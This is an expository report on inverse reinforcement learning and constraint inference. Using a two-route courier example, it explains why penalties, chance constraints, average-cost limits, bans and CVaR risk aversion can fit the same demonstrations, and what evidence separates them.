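# Why risk aversion, chance constraints and hard prohibitions can produce the same demonstrations, and what evidence separates them

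## Four explanations of one cautious choice

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to act by observing a person or another program, the demonstrator, carry out a task. The learner has to infer much of this from what the demonstrator avoids, such as when a driver stays out of the bus lane or a robot arm keeps clear of one corner of the workbench. To respect the reason for the avoidance, the learner has to identify it, but the behavior often fits several reasons.

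A cautious choice has at least four possible explanations. The demonstrator may assign a fixed penalty to the bad outcome (a violation) and risk it only when the gain is large enough. It may be averse to risk and give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. It may tolerate the risk as long as the probability of a violation stays under some limit. Or it may refuse every option that could end in a violation, whatever the gain. A learner that takes over the job would have to behave differently in each case, but many careful demonstrations can fit all four explanations equally well.

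### Decisions, policies and demonstrations

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a) is what the agent gains by taking that action in that state. The model also includes a probability for each starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions that results when the demonstrator follows its policy.

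A policy's average behavior fits into one table of numbers, its occupancy measure. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it as the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there, scaled so that the numbers add up to one:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at time t)

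Multiplying each entry of the occupancy measure by its reward and summing gives the policy's expected discounted reward, up to the factor 1 − γ. Expected discounted cost is calculated the same way. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and cost, though the totals from individual runs may vary around those averages quite differently.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Ng and Russell posed the IRL problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and named its main difficulty, degeneracy, which means that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint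 Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the most trivial example is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner already knows the reward and infers only the constraint, which *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the "do not do that" part of the task. Roughly, if the demonstrator passed up an available path with a higher reward, the learner concludes that something must have forbidden it. Knowing the reward is a strong assumption, and researchers make it partly out of necessity. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, admit that it is hard to say whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or doing both, and take the reward as known for simplicity. But even when the reward is known, a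 prohibition is only one possible explanation for the demonstrator's choice.

### The courier and the two routes

A courier can deliver parcels by two routes. The long route is safe, and its value is set to zero. The short route earns g more units of reward but, with probability p, takes the courier into a forbidden zone. Both the courier and the learner know g and p.

A penalized-reward courier subtracts a fixed penalty K from its reward for each entry into the zone and maximizes the expected total. With K = 400 the short route is worth g − 400p, so the courier takes it when g exceeds 400p.

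A chance-constrained courier takes the short route if p is at most 0.01 on that trip. As long as g is positive, its size makes no difference.

A strictly constrained courier takes it only if p = 0.

The risk-averse courier counts an entry into the zone as a loss of only 20. A courier who maximized the expected total with that loss would take the short route at g = 5 and p = 0.02, since 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 4.6 exceeds the long route's 0. The risk-averse courier instead ranks routes by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. This fraction, β, sets how cautious the courier is. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives CVaR as the ordinary mean when β = 1 and the worst case when β = 0. Out of 100 trips on the short route with these values of g and p, two end in the zone, at 5 − 20 = −15 each. The worst five trips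 are those two and three ordinary ones at +5. Together they average −3, which is below the long route's 0, so the courier takes the long route.

The courier's choice depends on how CVaR is defined. *Return Capping* (2025) defines it by an integral over the worst fraction of outcomes, which amounts to the calculation just made. Many papers use a shorter formula, the average of all outcomes at or below the 5% mark, which holds for continuous outcomes. But the courier has only two possible outcomes, and the 5% mark falls on the better one, +5. The shorter formula would therefore average over every trip, giving 4.6, and the courier would take the short route.

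In general, this courier takes the short route when g exceeds the average loss over the worst twentieth of outcomes. That average is 400p for p up to 0.05 and 20 for any higher p, because the loss of 20 then fills the whole twentieth. CVaR is only one way to be risk-averse. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) models demonstrators with a family of such measures, in which caring only about the mean is a special case.

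Now suppose that the learner sees the courier take the long route at g = 5 and p = 0.02.

| Courier | Takes the short route when | At g = 5, p = 0.02 | Other settings that fit the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized-reward, K = 400 | g > 400p | 5 is less than 8: long route | any K of 250 or more |
| Chance-constrained, limit 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | 0.02 is over the limit: long route | any limit below 0.02 |
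| Strictly constrained | p = 0 | p is positive: long route | none, as there is nothing to set |
| Risk-averse, worst 5%, loss 20 | g > 400p up to p = 0.05, then g > 20 | 5 is less than 8: long route | at 5%, any loss of 12.5 or more |

### What the refusal leaves open

The last column gives the courier's feasible set, which contains all the prices, limits and losses under which the observed choice is the best one. For rewards, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this as the set of all objectives the demonstrator may be optimizing. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) apply the same idea to constraints and learn the whole set of feasible costs, because demonstrations do not single out one of them.

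More data of the same kind do not shrink the set. If the learner watches a thousand trips at g = 5 and p = 0.02, and the courier takes the long route every time, K may still be anything from 250 up. Repetition would help more if the courier sometimes made mistakes, because it would at least show how often. Some methods break the tie by preferring the smallest constraint that explains the behavior. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, draw a small grid world in which three different forbidden regions all explain the same detour, and favor the region that forces the detour over those that lie off the path. This is a sensible way to choose among bans, but it gives no reason to prefer a ban to a penalty.

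An explanation is identifiable if the data determine it up to differences that change no behavior of interest. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task, and argue that identification should require only finding the right equivalence class. In their setting, where rewards attach to states, two rewards are equivalent exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. Similarly, Gaurav and colleagues note that multiplying a cost and its limit by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged.

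By that standard, the trip at g = 5 does not identify the courier's penalty K. At a gain of 6, a courier with K = 250 takes the short route, because it needs a gain of more than 5, while a courier with K = 400 stays on the long route. Identifiability also depends on which situations are "of interest". The penalized-reward courier with K = 400 and the risk-averse courier follow the same rule for every p up to 0.05, so there is no need to tell them apart in a city where no short cut is riskier than that. Where p can reach 0.1, a gain of 30 separates them. The risk-averse courier needs a gain of more than 20 and takes the short route, while the penalized-reward courier needs more than 40 and stays on the long route.

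A limit can also hide how much a demonstrator wants the option it restricts. A chance-constrained courier turns down the short route at p = 0.02 whether it would gain 5 or 5,000. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for demonstrators who choose somewhat randomly, favoring actions with more reward. Without constraints, their behavior determines the reward up to a well-understood reshuffling between states. This no longer holds once a constraint is active, meaning that the demonstrator is up against the limit. In the paper's example, there is one state with two actions, and the second action may make up at most three quarters of the choices. If the demonstrator chooses it exactly that often, the reward for that action may be just high enough to reach the cap or a thousand times higher.

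### Three things called a constraint

So far "limit" has meant a limit on one trip. Researchers use the word "constraint" more loosely, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven versions. The differences that matter for explaining a demonstrator are between a limit on an average, a limit on a probability, and a ban.

The standard model of a **limit on average cost** is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds to the MDP a cost for each state and action and a limit on the policy's expected total cost. Gaurav and colleagues illustrate it with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". Under an expected-cost constraint, some runs may use more than 3 units if the average over all runs does not.

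A limit on the average lets the courier take some risky trips that the same limit on each trip would forbid. Suppose an entry into the zone costs 1 and the limit on the average is 0.01. At p = 0.02, the courier can toss a coin before each trip and take the short route half of the time, which averages 0.01 entries and earns an extra 2.5 units of reward per trip. Yue and colleagues prove more generally that if some action would have earned more than the demonstrator's own, the demonstrator's expected cost must equal the limit. A courier who never takes the short route has an expected cost of zero. So if the courier can mix routes, always refusing the short route at p = 0.02 rules out every positive limit on the average, but is still consistent with any limit below 0.02 on each trip.

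**A limit on probability.** Here the agent limits the chance that any violation happens. If the limit applies to the whole policy, including the coin toss, the coin works as before because the overall chance of a violation is 0.01. The chance-constrained courier in the table applies the limit to the route actually chosen, so tossing a coin doesn't help. The limit may also apply to each step instead of the whole trip. A route with five stretches, each with an independent 0.5% risk, meets a 1% limit on every stretch but has a total risk of about 2.5%.

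The average number of violations on a trip is never smaller than the probability of a violation, and the two are equal when a trip can include at most one. Suppose a wrong turn has probability 0.004 and leads through three forbidden blocks. The probability of a violation is 0.004, which is under a limit of 0.01, but the average number of forbidden blocks entered is 0.012, which exceeds it. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on the expected count is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on the same principle, so that keeping the average within bounds also keeps the probability within bounds, apart from an error that goes to zero as discounting does. Some policies still satisfy the probability limit and fail the average one, and a learner that fits the wrong kind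 of limit will misjudge them.

**A ban** must hold on every run, not just on average. In the constrained model, it corresponds to a cost limit of zero, because if costs are never negative and their average is zero, no run with positive probability has any cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much a limit on every run can differ from a limit on the average, using a tiny MDP in which each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move right ends both. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay at 5, the paper's solution goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It earns the same average reward, but about a third of its runs take more than 5 units of damage. The two policies can be told apart by their individual runs, but not by average visit counts (an occupancy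 measure without discounting), because both go left equally often on average.

A ban is simplest when the result of each action is certain. Scobee and Sastry represent a ban as a set of state-action pairs that the agent may never use, and note that its meaning becomes less obvious once transitions are random. A ban on the forbidden zone could cover only driving into it on purpose, or every route that might end there. The strictly constrained courier follows the second reading. Gaurav and colleagues observe that the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero in a random world, so few real couriers could do the same.

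A learner that only has to repeat the courier's job under the same conditions doesn't need to know which explanation is correct. Amin and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, noting that if the task never changes, the learner can copy the first demonstration and be right every time after. In the experiments of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), imitation did exactly as well as a method that learned the constraints, until the environment changed and imitation became unsafe. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned penalty can also fail to keep a policy safe after such a change. In the courier example, the long route is right for all four couriers at g = 5 and p = 0.02, but two of them would take the short one if g were 50.

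## How a price on violations reproduces a constraint

An agent that obeys a limit on cost and an agent that pays a price for each unit of cost can follow the same policy. Lagrangian duality, a standard tool in optimization, gives the conditions under which this happens and the price required. The theory fits an expected-cost constraint best, so for most of this section the courier limits its average number of entries into the forbidden zone to 0.01 per trip and may choose randomly between the two routes.

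### From a limit to a price

Occupancy measures make the constrained problem easy to write down. Let c(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s, and let b be the limit on expected cost, scaled by 1 − γ like the occupancy measure itself. The agent then has to

maximize Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) subject to Σ c(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ b

over all the occupancy measures d that some policy can produce. These are the tables of nonnegative numbers that satisfy one equation for each state s′, where ν(s′) is the probability of starting there:

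Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ν(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

The left side is how often the agent is in s′. The right side adds up how often it starts there and how often it arrives from somewhere else. The theory works because all of these expressions are linear in d.

The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective. It charges the agent λ for each unit of cost above the limit and credits it λ for each unit below:

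L(d, λ) = Σ r d − λ (Σ c d − b) = Σ (r − λc) d + λb

Here λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. The last term, λb, is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes L is the best policy for the reward r − λc. An agent with that reward is a penalized-reward agent with price λ.

Let V be the most reward the agent can earn within the limit, and let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy can reach at price λ. D(λ) is never less than V, because a policy that stays within the limit has an L at least as high as its reward. Strong duality means that D(λ*) = V at some price λ*. At that price, the best constrained policy is also optimal for the penalized-reward agent, because its L is at least V and no policy's L exceeds V. The same argument shows that either the policy uses up the limit exactly or the price is zero.

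Slater's condition guarantees that such a price exists. In its usual form, it requires some policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The courier's long route meets this requirement, because its expected cost is 0 and the limit is 0.01.

Suppose the courier takes the short route on a share q of its trips, at g = 5 and p = 0.02. Then L = q(5 − 0.02λ) + 0.01λ. When the price λ is below 250, the best share is 1 and D(λ) = 5 − 0.01λ. When it is above 250, the best share is 0 and D(λ) = 0.01λ. D is lowest at λ = 250, where it equals 2.5, the reward the courier earns by taking the short route on half of its trips. The multiplier is also the reward gained per unit of risk when the limit is loosened. If the limit rose from 0.010 to 0.011, the courier could take the short route on 55% of trips and earn 2.75. That is 0.25 more reward for 0.001 more risk, or 250 per unit, which is why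 this report calls the multiplier an implied price.

Duality guarantees only that the constrained policy is among the best policies at the implied price, and others may be equally good. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get an exact match by adding regularization. Their agent maximizes Σ r d − f(d), where f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward with no straight stretches. The usual f is the negative entropy of the agent's choices, and subtracting it favors spreading those choices out. With this f, the agent picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value, so it takes low-value actions rarely but never rules them out.

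If f is strictly convex, the objective has a single maximum. Under Slater's condition, the constrained problem with reward r therefore has the same unique solution as the unconstrained problem with reward r − λ*c (Proposition 3.4 of the paper, where the second reward is written r − Ψξ*). A learner who sees only this solution cannot tell which problem the demonstrator was solving.

### A strong preference under a cap

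In the two-action example from the previous section, the first action is worth 0, the second is worth 2, and f is the negative entropy. Without the cap, the demonstrator would choose the second action with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 88% of the time, but the cap limits this to 75%.

A demonstrator with no cap and a weaker preference chooses the second action three times as often as the first if the second action's reward is higher by ln 3, about 1.10. It then behaves the same as the demonstrator with a cap and a reward gap of 2. The multiplier is the difference between the two gaps, 0.90.

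Any other reward gap of at least ln 3 fits equally well if the multiplier equals the excess over ln 3. For a gap of 1,000, the multiplier is 998.90. The behavior determines only the reward minus the price, and more data only make the estimate of that difference more precise. Removing the cap would distinguish the explanations, because the demonstrator with a gap of 2 would go up to 88% and the one with a gap of 1.10 would stay at 75%. This is why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set much stricter requirements for a reward that has to transfer to new environments.

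The match also requires that the learner's candidate rewards include r − λ*c, so the learner must be able to place the penalty where the limit applies. The paper tests this in a grid world of 36 cells, where the demonstrator may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two blocks of cells. One learner did not model the limits and could place rewards only on the 20 cells along the edge. Its occupancy measure differed from the demonstrator's by a total of 0.095. When it could place rewards on any cell, the difference fell to 0.009. Learners that modeled the limits came within 0.00001 with either set of rewards.

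### Every reward that fits

Theorem 4.5 of the same paper describes the feasible set in full. Under Slater's condition, an occupancy measure d is optimal for a reward exactly when that reward is a sum of four parts. The first is the slope of f at d. When f is negative entropy, this slope is the logarithm of the probability of each choice, up to a constant, so the learner can compute it from the behavior. The other three are changes to the reward that leave the behavior optimal.

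One such change, potential shaping, assigns any number η(s) to each state s and adds η(s) − γE[η(s′)] to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the η of the starting state, so every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In the example with one state, shaping adds the same constant to the reward for both actions.

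When a limit is active, the learner can also add any nonnegative multiple of its cost to the reward. If several limits are active, the learner can add any sum of such multiples. The set of these possible additions is called a cone. This is why the reward of the second action can rise without bound in the two-action example.

The remaining change is to lower the rewards of actions that the demonstrator never takes, which can be done without limit. Negative entropy rules this out because it makes the demonstrator take every action with positive probability, but other forms of regularization allow it. For example, if f is half the sum of the squared entries of d, a demonstrator with rewards 0 and 2 and no cap always chooses the second action, and any gap of at least 1 in that action's favor would produce the same choice. So even without a constraint, whether a learner can identify the reward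 depends on what it assumes about how the demonstrator's choices vary.

If a penalized-reward courier without regularization never takes the short route, the learner can lower that route's net reward indefinitely and still explain the refusal. This is why any K from 250 up explained it at g = 5 and p = 0.02. Under a ban, the limit of zero is also active, so the learner can raise the route's reward indefinitely too, and the refusals don't show how much the courier values the route.

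### What price matches a ban

Slater's condition fails for a ban, which sets the cost limit at zero, because no policy has an expected cost below zero. A price still works for the courier, since any K above g/p = 250 keeps it on the long route, just as a ban would.

This is possible because Slater's condition is sufficient for strong duality but not necessary. Without regularization, the constrained problem is a linear program, so strong duality requires only that some policy satisfy the constraints, and the long route does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise note that most of their results need only a condition weaker than Slater's, because linear constraints give the allowed set flat sides.

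With an average limit of 0.01, the implied price is exactly 250, but with a ban (a limit of zero), every price from 250 up solves the dual problem. One refusal therefore gives only a lower bound on the price, and that bound depends on the trip. If the courier also refuses at g = 50, the bound rises to 2,500. If it refuses at g = 5 when the risk is 0.001, the bound is 5,000. For any finite list of trips, a price above the largest value of g/p reproduces the ban on all of them. If g/p can grow without limit, no single price reproduces the ban on every trip.

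A price reproduces a constraint less closely when the demonstrator maximizes expected reward plus a weighted entropy term, which makes its choices partly random. With that weight set to 1, the courier takes the short route about 5% of the time at K = 400 and about once in three million trips at K = 1,000. No finite price reduces the probability to zero. If a learner assumes this kind of demonstrator and sees only refusals, raising K always improves the fit, so its estimate of K rises without limit unless it also makes an assumption about which prices are plausible.

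A penalty on violations can also reproduce the choices of the chance-constrained courier from the previous section, which takes the short route only if the risk on that trip is at most 0.01. Suppose the gain is always 5. A penalized-reward courier with K = 500 takes the short route when 5 exceeds 500p, that is, when p is below 0.01. The two couriers agree at every level of risk except exactly 0.01, where the penalized-reward courier is indifferent. As long as the gain stayed at 5, a learner could hardly tell them apart, even after seeing them face every possible risk. At a gain of 10, though, the penalty would have to be 1,000 for the two to match.

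### Learning a price in place of a limit

If a price can reproduce a limit, a learner may be able to infer constraints without ever modeling a limit. Methods for inferring constraints usually nest three searches: one over costs, one over the multiplier that enforces the limit, and one over policies. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the search over multipliers is often unnecessary. Write J(π, r) for the expected total reward of policy π, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. The usual methods solve

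max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

In words, they look for a cost c and a multiplier λ under which the demonstrator does as well as possible compared with its strongest rival. But c and λ appear only as the product λc. If the set of candidate costs is a convex cone, it contains every nonnegative multiple of each cost in it, so λc is already a candidate. Searching over λ then adds nothing, and the problem reduces to searching for a penalty.

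The theorem assumes that the reward is known. Its second part, in which ordinary IRL solves the constraint problem exactly, also assumes that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with no restriction on the weights, and that the set of policies is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. The cone condition excludes a common way of modeling constraints, in which a classifier labels each state and action as allowed or forbidden. A classifier's output can't exceed 1, so doubling a candidate cost may produce one the classifier can't represent.

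Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on an existing benchmark of five simulated bodies: an ant, a half cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. The benchmark includes the demonstrations, and its constraints mostly forbid part of the range of horizontal positions. The team mainly compared the simpler method with a standard one that infers a constraint with a multiplier. They trained each method five times in each environment and measured how often an episode included a violation and how much reward the agent collected before its first one.

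The plain penalty method violated the constraints less often than the rival method, significantly so on three of the four summary statistics. Its rewards were generally higher, but not always significantly. An improved version earned significantly higher rewards on all four statistics and violated the constraints significantly less on three. Most of the improvement came from replacing the hard cutoff that kept the learned cost in range with a term that pulls the cost toward zero wherever the demonstrator goes.

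In a further test on the half cheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The penalty method and the rival method both kept their own violations near zero. The penalty method earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

The comparison is flawed, as the paper acknowledges, because the two methods used different algorithms to optimize their policies. When the team rebuilt the rival method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between training runs. The experiments still support the narrower claim that fitting a penalty can work about as well as fitting a constraint, even when the demonstrations come from a constrained task. A penalty that fits well is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator was acting under a penalty. Hugessen and colleagues argue that the learned cost can still serve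 as a constraint in a new task if the learner finds a new multiplier, while the results of Yue, Wang and colleagues suggest that reusing the penalty itself is risky.

### Where a price leaves the policy open

Without regularization, a price on violations cannot fully reproduce the limit, because no price makes an even split between the two routes the penalized-reward courier's only best choice. With g = 5 and p = 0.02, a price of K = 250 makes the short route worth 5 − 0.02 × 250 = 0, the same as the long one. The courier is then indifferent between all shares of short trips, including those that break the limit. It always takes the short route at K = 249 and never takes it at K = 251.

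In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier solves the constrained problem. The optimal policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't. Any single reward that makes the randomized policy optimal must therefore make other policies optimal too. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who picks at random, but only picking at random leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

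In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy randomizes in no more states than there are constraints. A courier with one limit therefore needs to randomize at no more than one junction, however many junctions the city has.

The best mix of actions in a state can also depend on how often the agent starts in other states, which would not matter to a penalized-reward agent facing a fixed price. In an example from the same essay, an agent starts in either a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a reward but uses up some of the allowance set by a constraint on a second reward, while starting on the right adds to that allowance. An agent that starts on the left three quarters of the time must stay there with probability 2/3. If it starts there only half of the time, it can always move.

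Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a more striking example of this failure in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

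We can replace the two requirements with rewards for time in each region and make time at the base worth 1. If both regions are worth less than 1, the agent is at the base half of the time, as often as the rules allow, and can't spend the required third of its time in each region. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy is equally good. No choice of weights singles out the policy the task requires. Strong duality holds here, so the weights give the right value for the best policy, but they don't identify the policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in general, the constrained optima are among the penalized optima at the right price, but they may be only a few of them.

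A learner can therefore treat mixing as evidence of a limit, but not as proof. A penalized-reward courier could also mix if it were indifferent between the routes, and a demonstrator that chooses somewhat randomly mixes all the time. With an entropy weight of 1 and K = 250, a penalized-reward courier that chooses somewhat randomly would take each route exactly half the time at g = 5.

The absence of mixing is also hard to interpret. Szepesvári points out that randomized decisions are hard to justify in many applications, because people want decisions that can be explained and reproduced. If a courier with an average limit of 0.01 doesn't randomize and treats every trip alike, it has to take the long route every time at p = 0.02, earning 0 per trip instead of the 2.5 it could earn by mixing. A ban, or any price above 250, would produce the same behavior.

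### The implied price moves

A limit and a penalty differ most clearly when the trip changes. Under a limit, the courier takes the same amount of risk as before and the implied penalty adjusts, while a fixed penalty lets the amount of risk change. The table compares a courier with an average limit of 0.01 and a courier with a fixed penalty of 400.

| Gain g | Risk p | Short trips under the limit | Implied price | Short trips at K = 400 |
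|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | half | 250 | none |
| 10 | 0.02 | half | 500 | all |
| 5 | 0.04 | a quarter | 125 | none |
| 5 | 0.005 | all | 0 | all |

When the gain doubles from 5 to 10, the constrained courier behaves the same, but the price that would explain its behavior doubles from 250 to 500. A learner that inferred K = 250 from the first row would predict that the courier always takes the short route in the second. When the risk doubles instead, the courier halves its share of short trips and the implied price falls to 125. At a risk of 0.005 the limit no longer binds, and the price is zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that, in general, suitable penalties depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent often doesn't know.

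Their solution is to let the price change during the task. The agent treats the current price as part of its state and learns in advance what to do at each possible price. During the task, it raises the price of a requirement when it falls short of that requirement and lowers the price when it does more than enough. They prove that the resulting behavior meets the requirements in the long run and earns nearly the most reward possible, even though the policy never converges.

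Suppose the courier applies this method with an internal price that starts at 249.5, rises by 1 after each short trip and falls by 1 after each long one. At 249.5 the short route is worth slightly more than 0, so the courier takes it. The price then rises to 250.5, so the courier takes the long route and the price falls back to 249.5. The courier keeps alternating between the routes and meets its average limit without randomizing. On any single trip it acts like a penalized-reward courier. The limit shows only in how each choice depends on earlier ones, so a learner that treats the trips as independent would miss it.

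### Rankings that no single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that some reward will always make a given policy optimal, at least if the policy doesn't randomize or depend on the past. They consider this too weak a standard for saying that a reward expresses a task. An agent rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

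Under this stricter standard, a single reward can replace several only if the agent's ranking of policies follows a fixed weighted sum of them. Maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold does not produce such a ranking, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the threshold. For example, under the average limit with g = 5 and p = 0.02, the courier most prefers to make half its trips short. Below one half, it prefers a larger share because short trips earn more. Any share above one half breaks the limit, so the courier ranks it below taking no short trips. With a penalty K instead of the limit, a share q is worth q(5 − 0.02K). This rises with q, falls with q or stays flat, so it never peaks between 0 and 1.

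*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces the conflict to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which characterize agents that maximize the expected value of some utility. One axiom, independence, says that if an agent prefers plan A to plan B, it must also prefer a mixture of A and a third plan to a mixture of B and that third plan in the same proportion. The paper uses an example with four possible histories to show that a constrained agent can violate independence.

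The courier with the average limit violates it too. It prefers tossing a fair coin between the routes (plan A) to always taking the short one (plan B), because plan B breaks the limit. Replacing half of the trips in each plan with the long route brings both plans within the limit. Plan A then takes the short route on a quarter of all trips and earns 1.25 per trip, while plan B takes it on half of them and earns 2.5, so the courier now prefers plan B. For a penalized-reward courier, the replacement halves the value of both plans, so its preference can't reverse at any price. But a courier that can choose any mix of routes picks its favorite and never has to choose between these two plans, so its ordinary deliveries don't reveal the reversal.

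## How risk aversion reproduces a price or a probability limit

A risk-averse courier can make the same choices as a courier with a fixed penalty for entering the zone or a limit on the probability of entering it, even though it has neither. For example, a courier that ranks routes by the worst 5% of outcomes follows the same rule as one with a penalty of 400, as long as the probability of entering the zone is at most 0.05. The match comes from a property that a large family of risk measures share.

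### Risk as a worst case over probabilities

A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain loss Z into a single number, and a risk-averse agent chooses the option with the lowest number. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* models people with coherent risk measures, which satisfy four axioms that Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999:

- Monotonicity: if Z is no larger than Z′ in every case, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
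- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount a to the loss adds the same amount to the risk, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the loss by k ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by k, so ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z).
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so combining two risks never makes them worse than they are separately.

Artzner and colleagues also proved that, with finitely many outcomes, the coherent risk measures are exactly those with the following dual form:

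ρ(Z) = max over q in Q of E_q[Z]

Here Q is a closed convex set of probability distributions over the possible outcomes. The agent judges each choice by its largest expected loss under any distribution in Q. If Q contains only the true distribution, the agent is risk-neutral. If Q contains every distribution, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome.

For CVaR, Q contains the distributions that give no outcome more than 1/β times its true probability. The limit is 1/β because, to average over the worst fraction β of outcomes, we drop all the others and divide the remaining probabilities by β so that they add up to one. With β = 0.05, a probability can grow at most 20-fold, so the courier treats a risk of 0.02 as if it were 0.4. This matches the earlier calculation, in which two of the worst five trips ended in the zone.

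The courier's rule follows directly. Suppose an entry into the zone costs L. The loss on the short route is −g, plus L with probability p. By translation invariance the gain g can be taken out, and the worst distribution in Q raises p to p/β, or to 1 if p/β is larger than that. The risk of the short route is therefore −g + min(p/β, 1) · L, while the risk of the long route is 0. The courier takes the short route when

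g > min(p/β, 1) · L

The table applies this rule with L = 20 and β = 0.05. The last column shows the penalty per entry that would make a penalized-reward courier need the same gain.

| True risk p | Risk after reweighting | Gain needed | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 8 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

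Above a risk of 0.05, the courier acts as if an entry were certain, so the matching penalty falls as the risk rises, until it reaches the true loss of 20.

The same rule can also look like a limit on probability. At a fixed gain g below 20, the risk-averse courier takes the short route when p is below βg/L. At a gain of 4 this threshold is 0.01, so it makes the same choice as the chance-constrained courier at every risk except exactly 0.01, where the risk-averse courier is indifferent. At a gain of 8 its apparent limit would be 0.02, and above a gain of 20 it would accept any risk.

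### An inflated probability or an inflated price

A learner who finds that a penalty of 400 fits the courier's trips can explain it in several ways. The courier may lose 400 when it enters the zone. It may lose 20 and inflate the probability of entry by a factor of 20 because β is 0.05, or lose 40 and inflate the probability by a factor of 10 because β is 0.1. The courier may also be risk-neutral, with a loss of 20, and believe that entry is 20 times more likely than it is. Only the product of the probability and the loss affects the choice, so no number of trips with risks up to 0.05 will let the learner tell these explanations apart.

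Singh, Lacotte and colleagues encounter the same product when they use their risk-sensitive method to try to infer a demonstrator's costs together with its attitude to risk. They write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to another car. Each term in the worst-case expectation then contains the reweighted probability v(j) of outcome j multiplied by the weight w(h) of feature h. Their algorithm treats each product z(j, h) = v(j)w(h) as a single unknown and can predict the demonstrator's choices from the products alone.

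Singh and colleagues separate the two factors by scaling the weights to sum to one, as the probabilities already do. Summing z over all outcomes then gives the weight of a feature, and summing it over all features gives the probability of an outcome. In a simulation with three outcomes and three features, the weights estimated from 200 demonstrations were close to the true ones.

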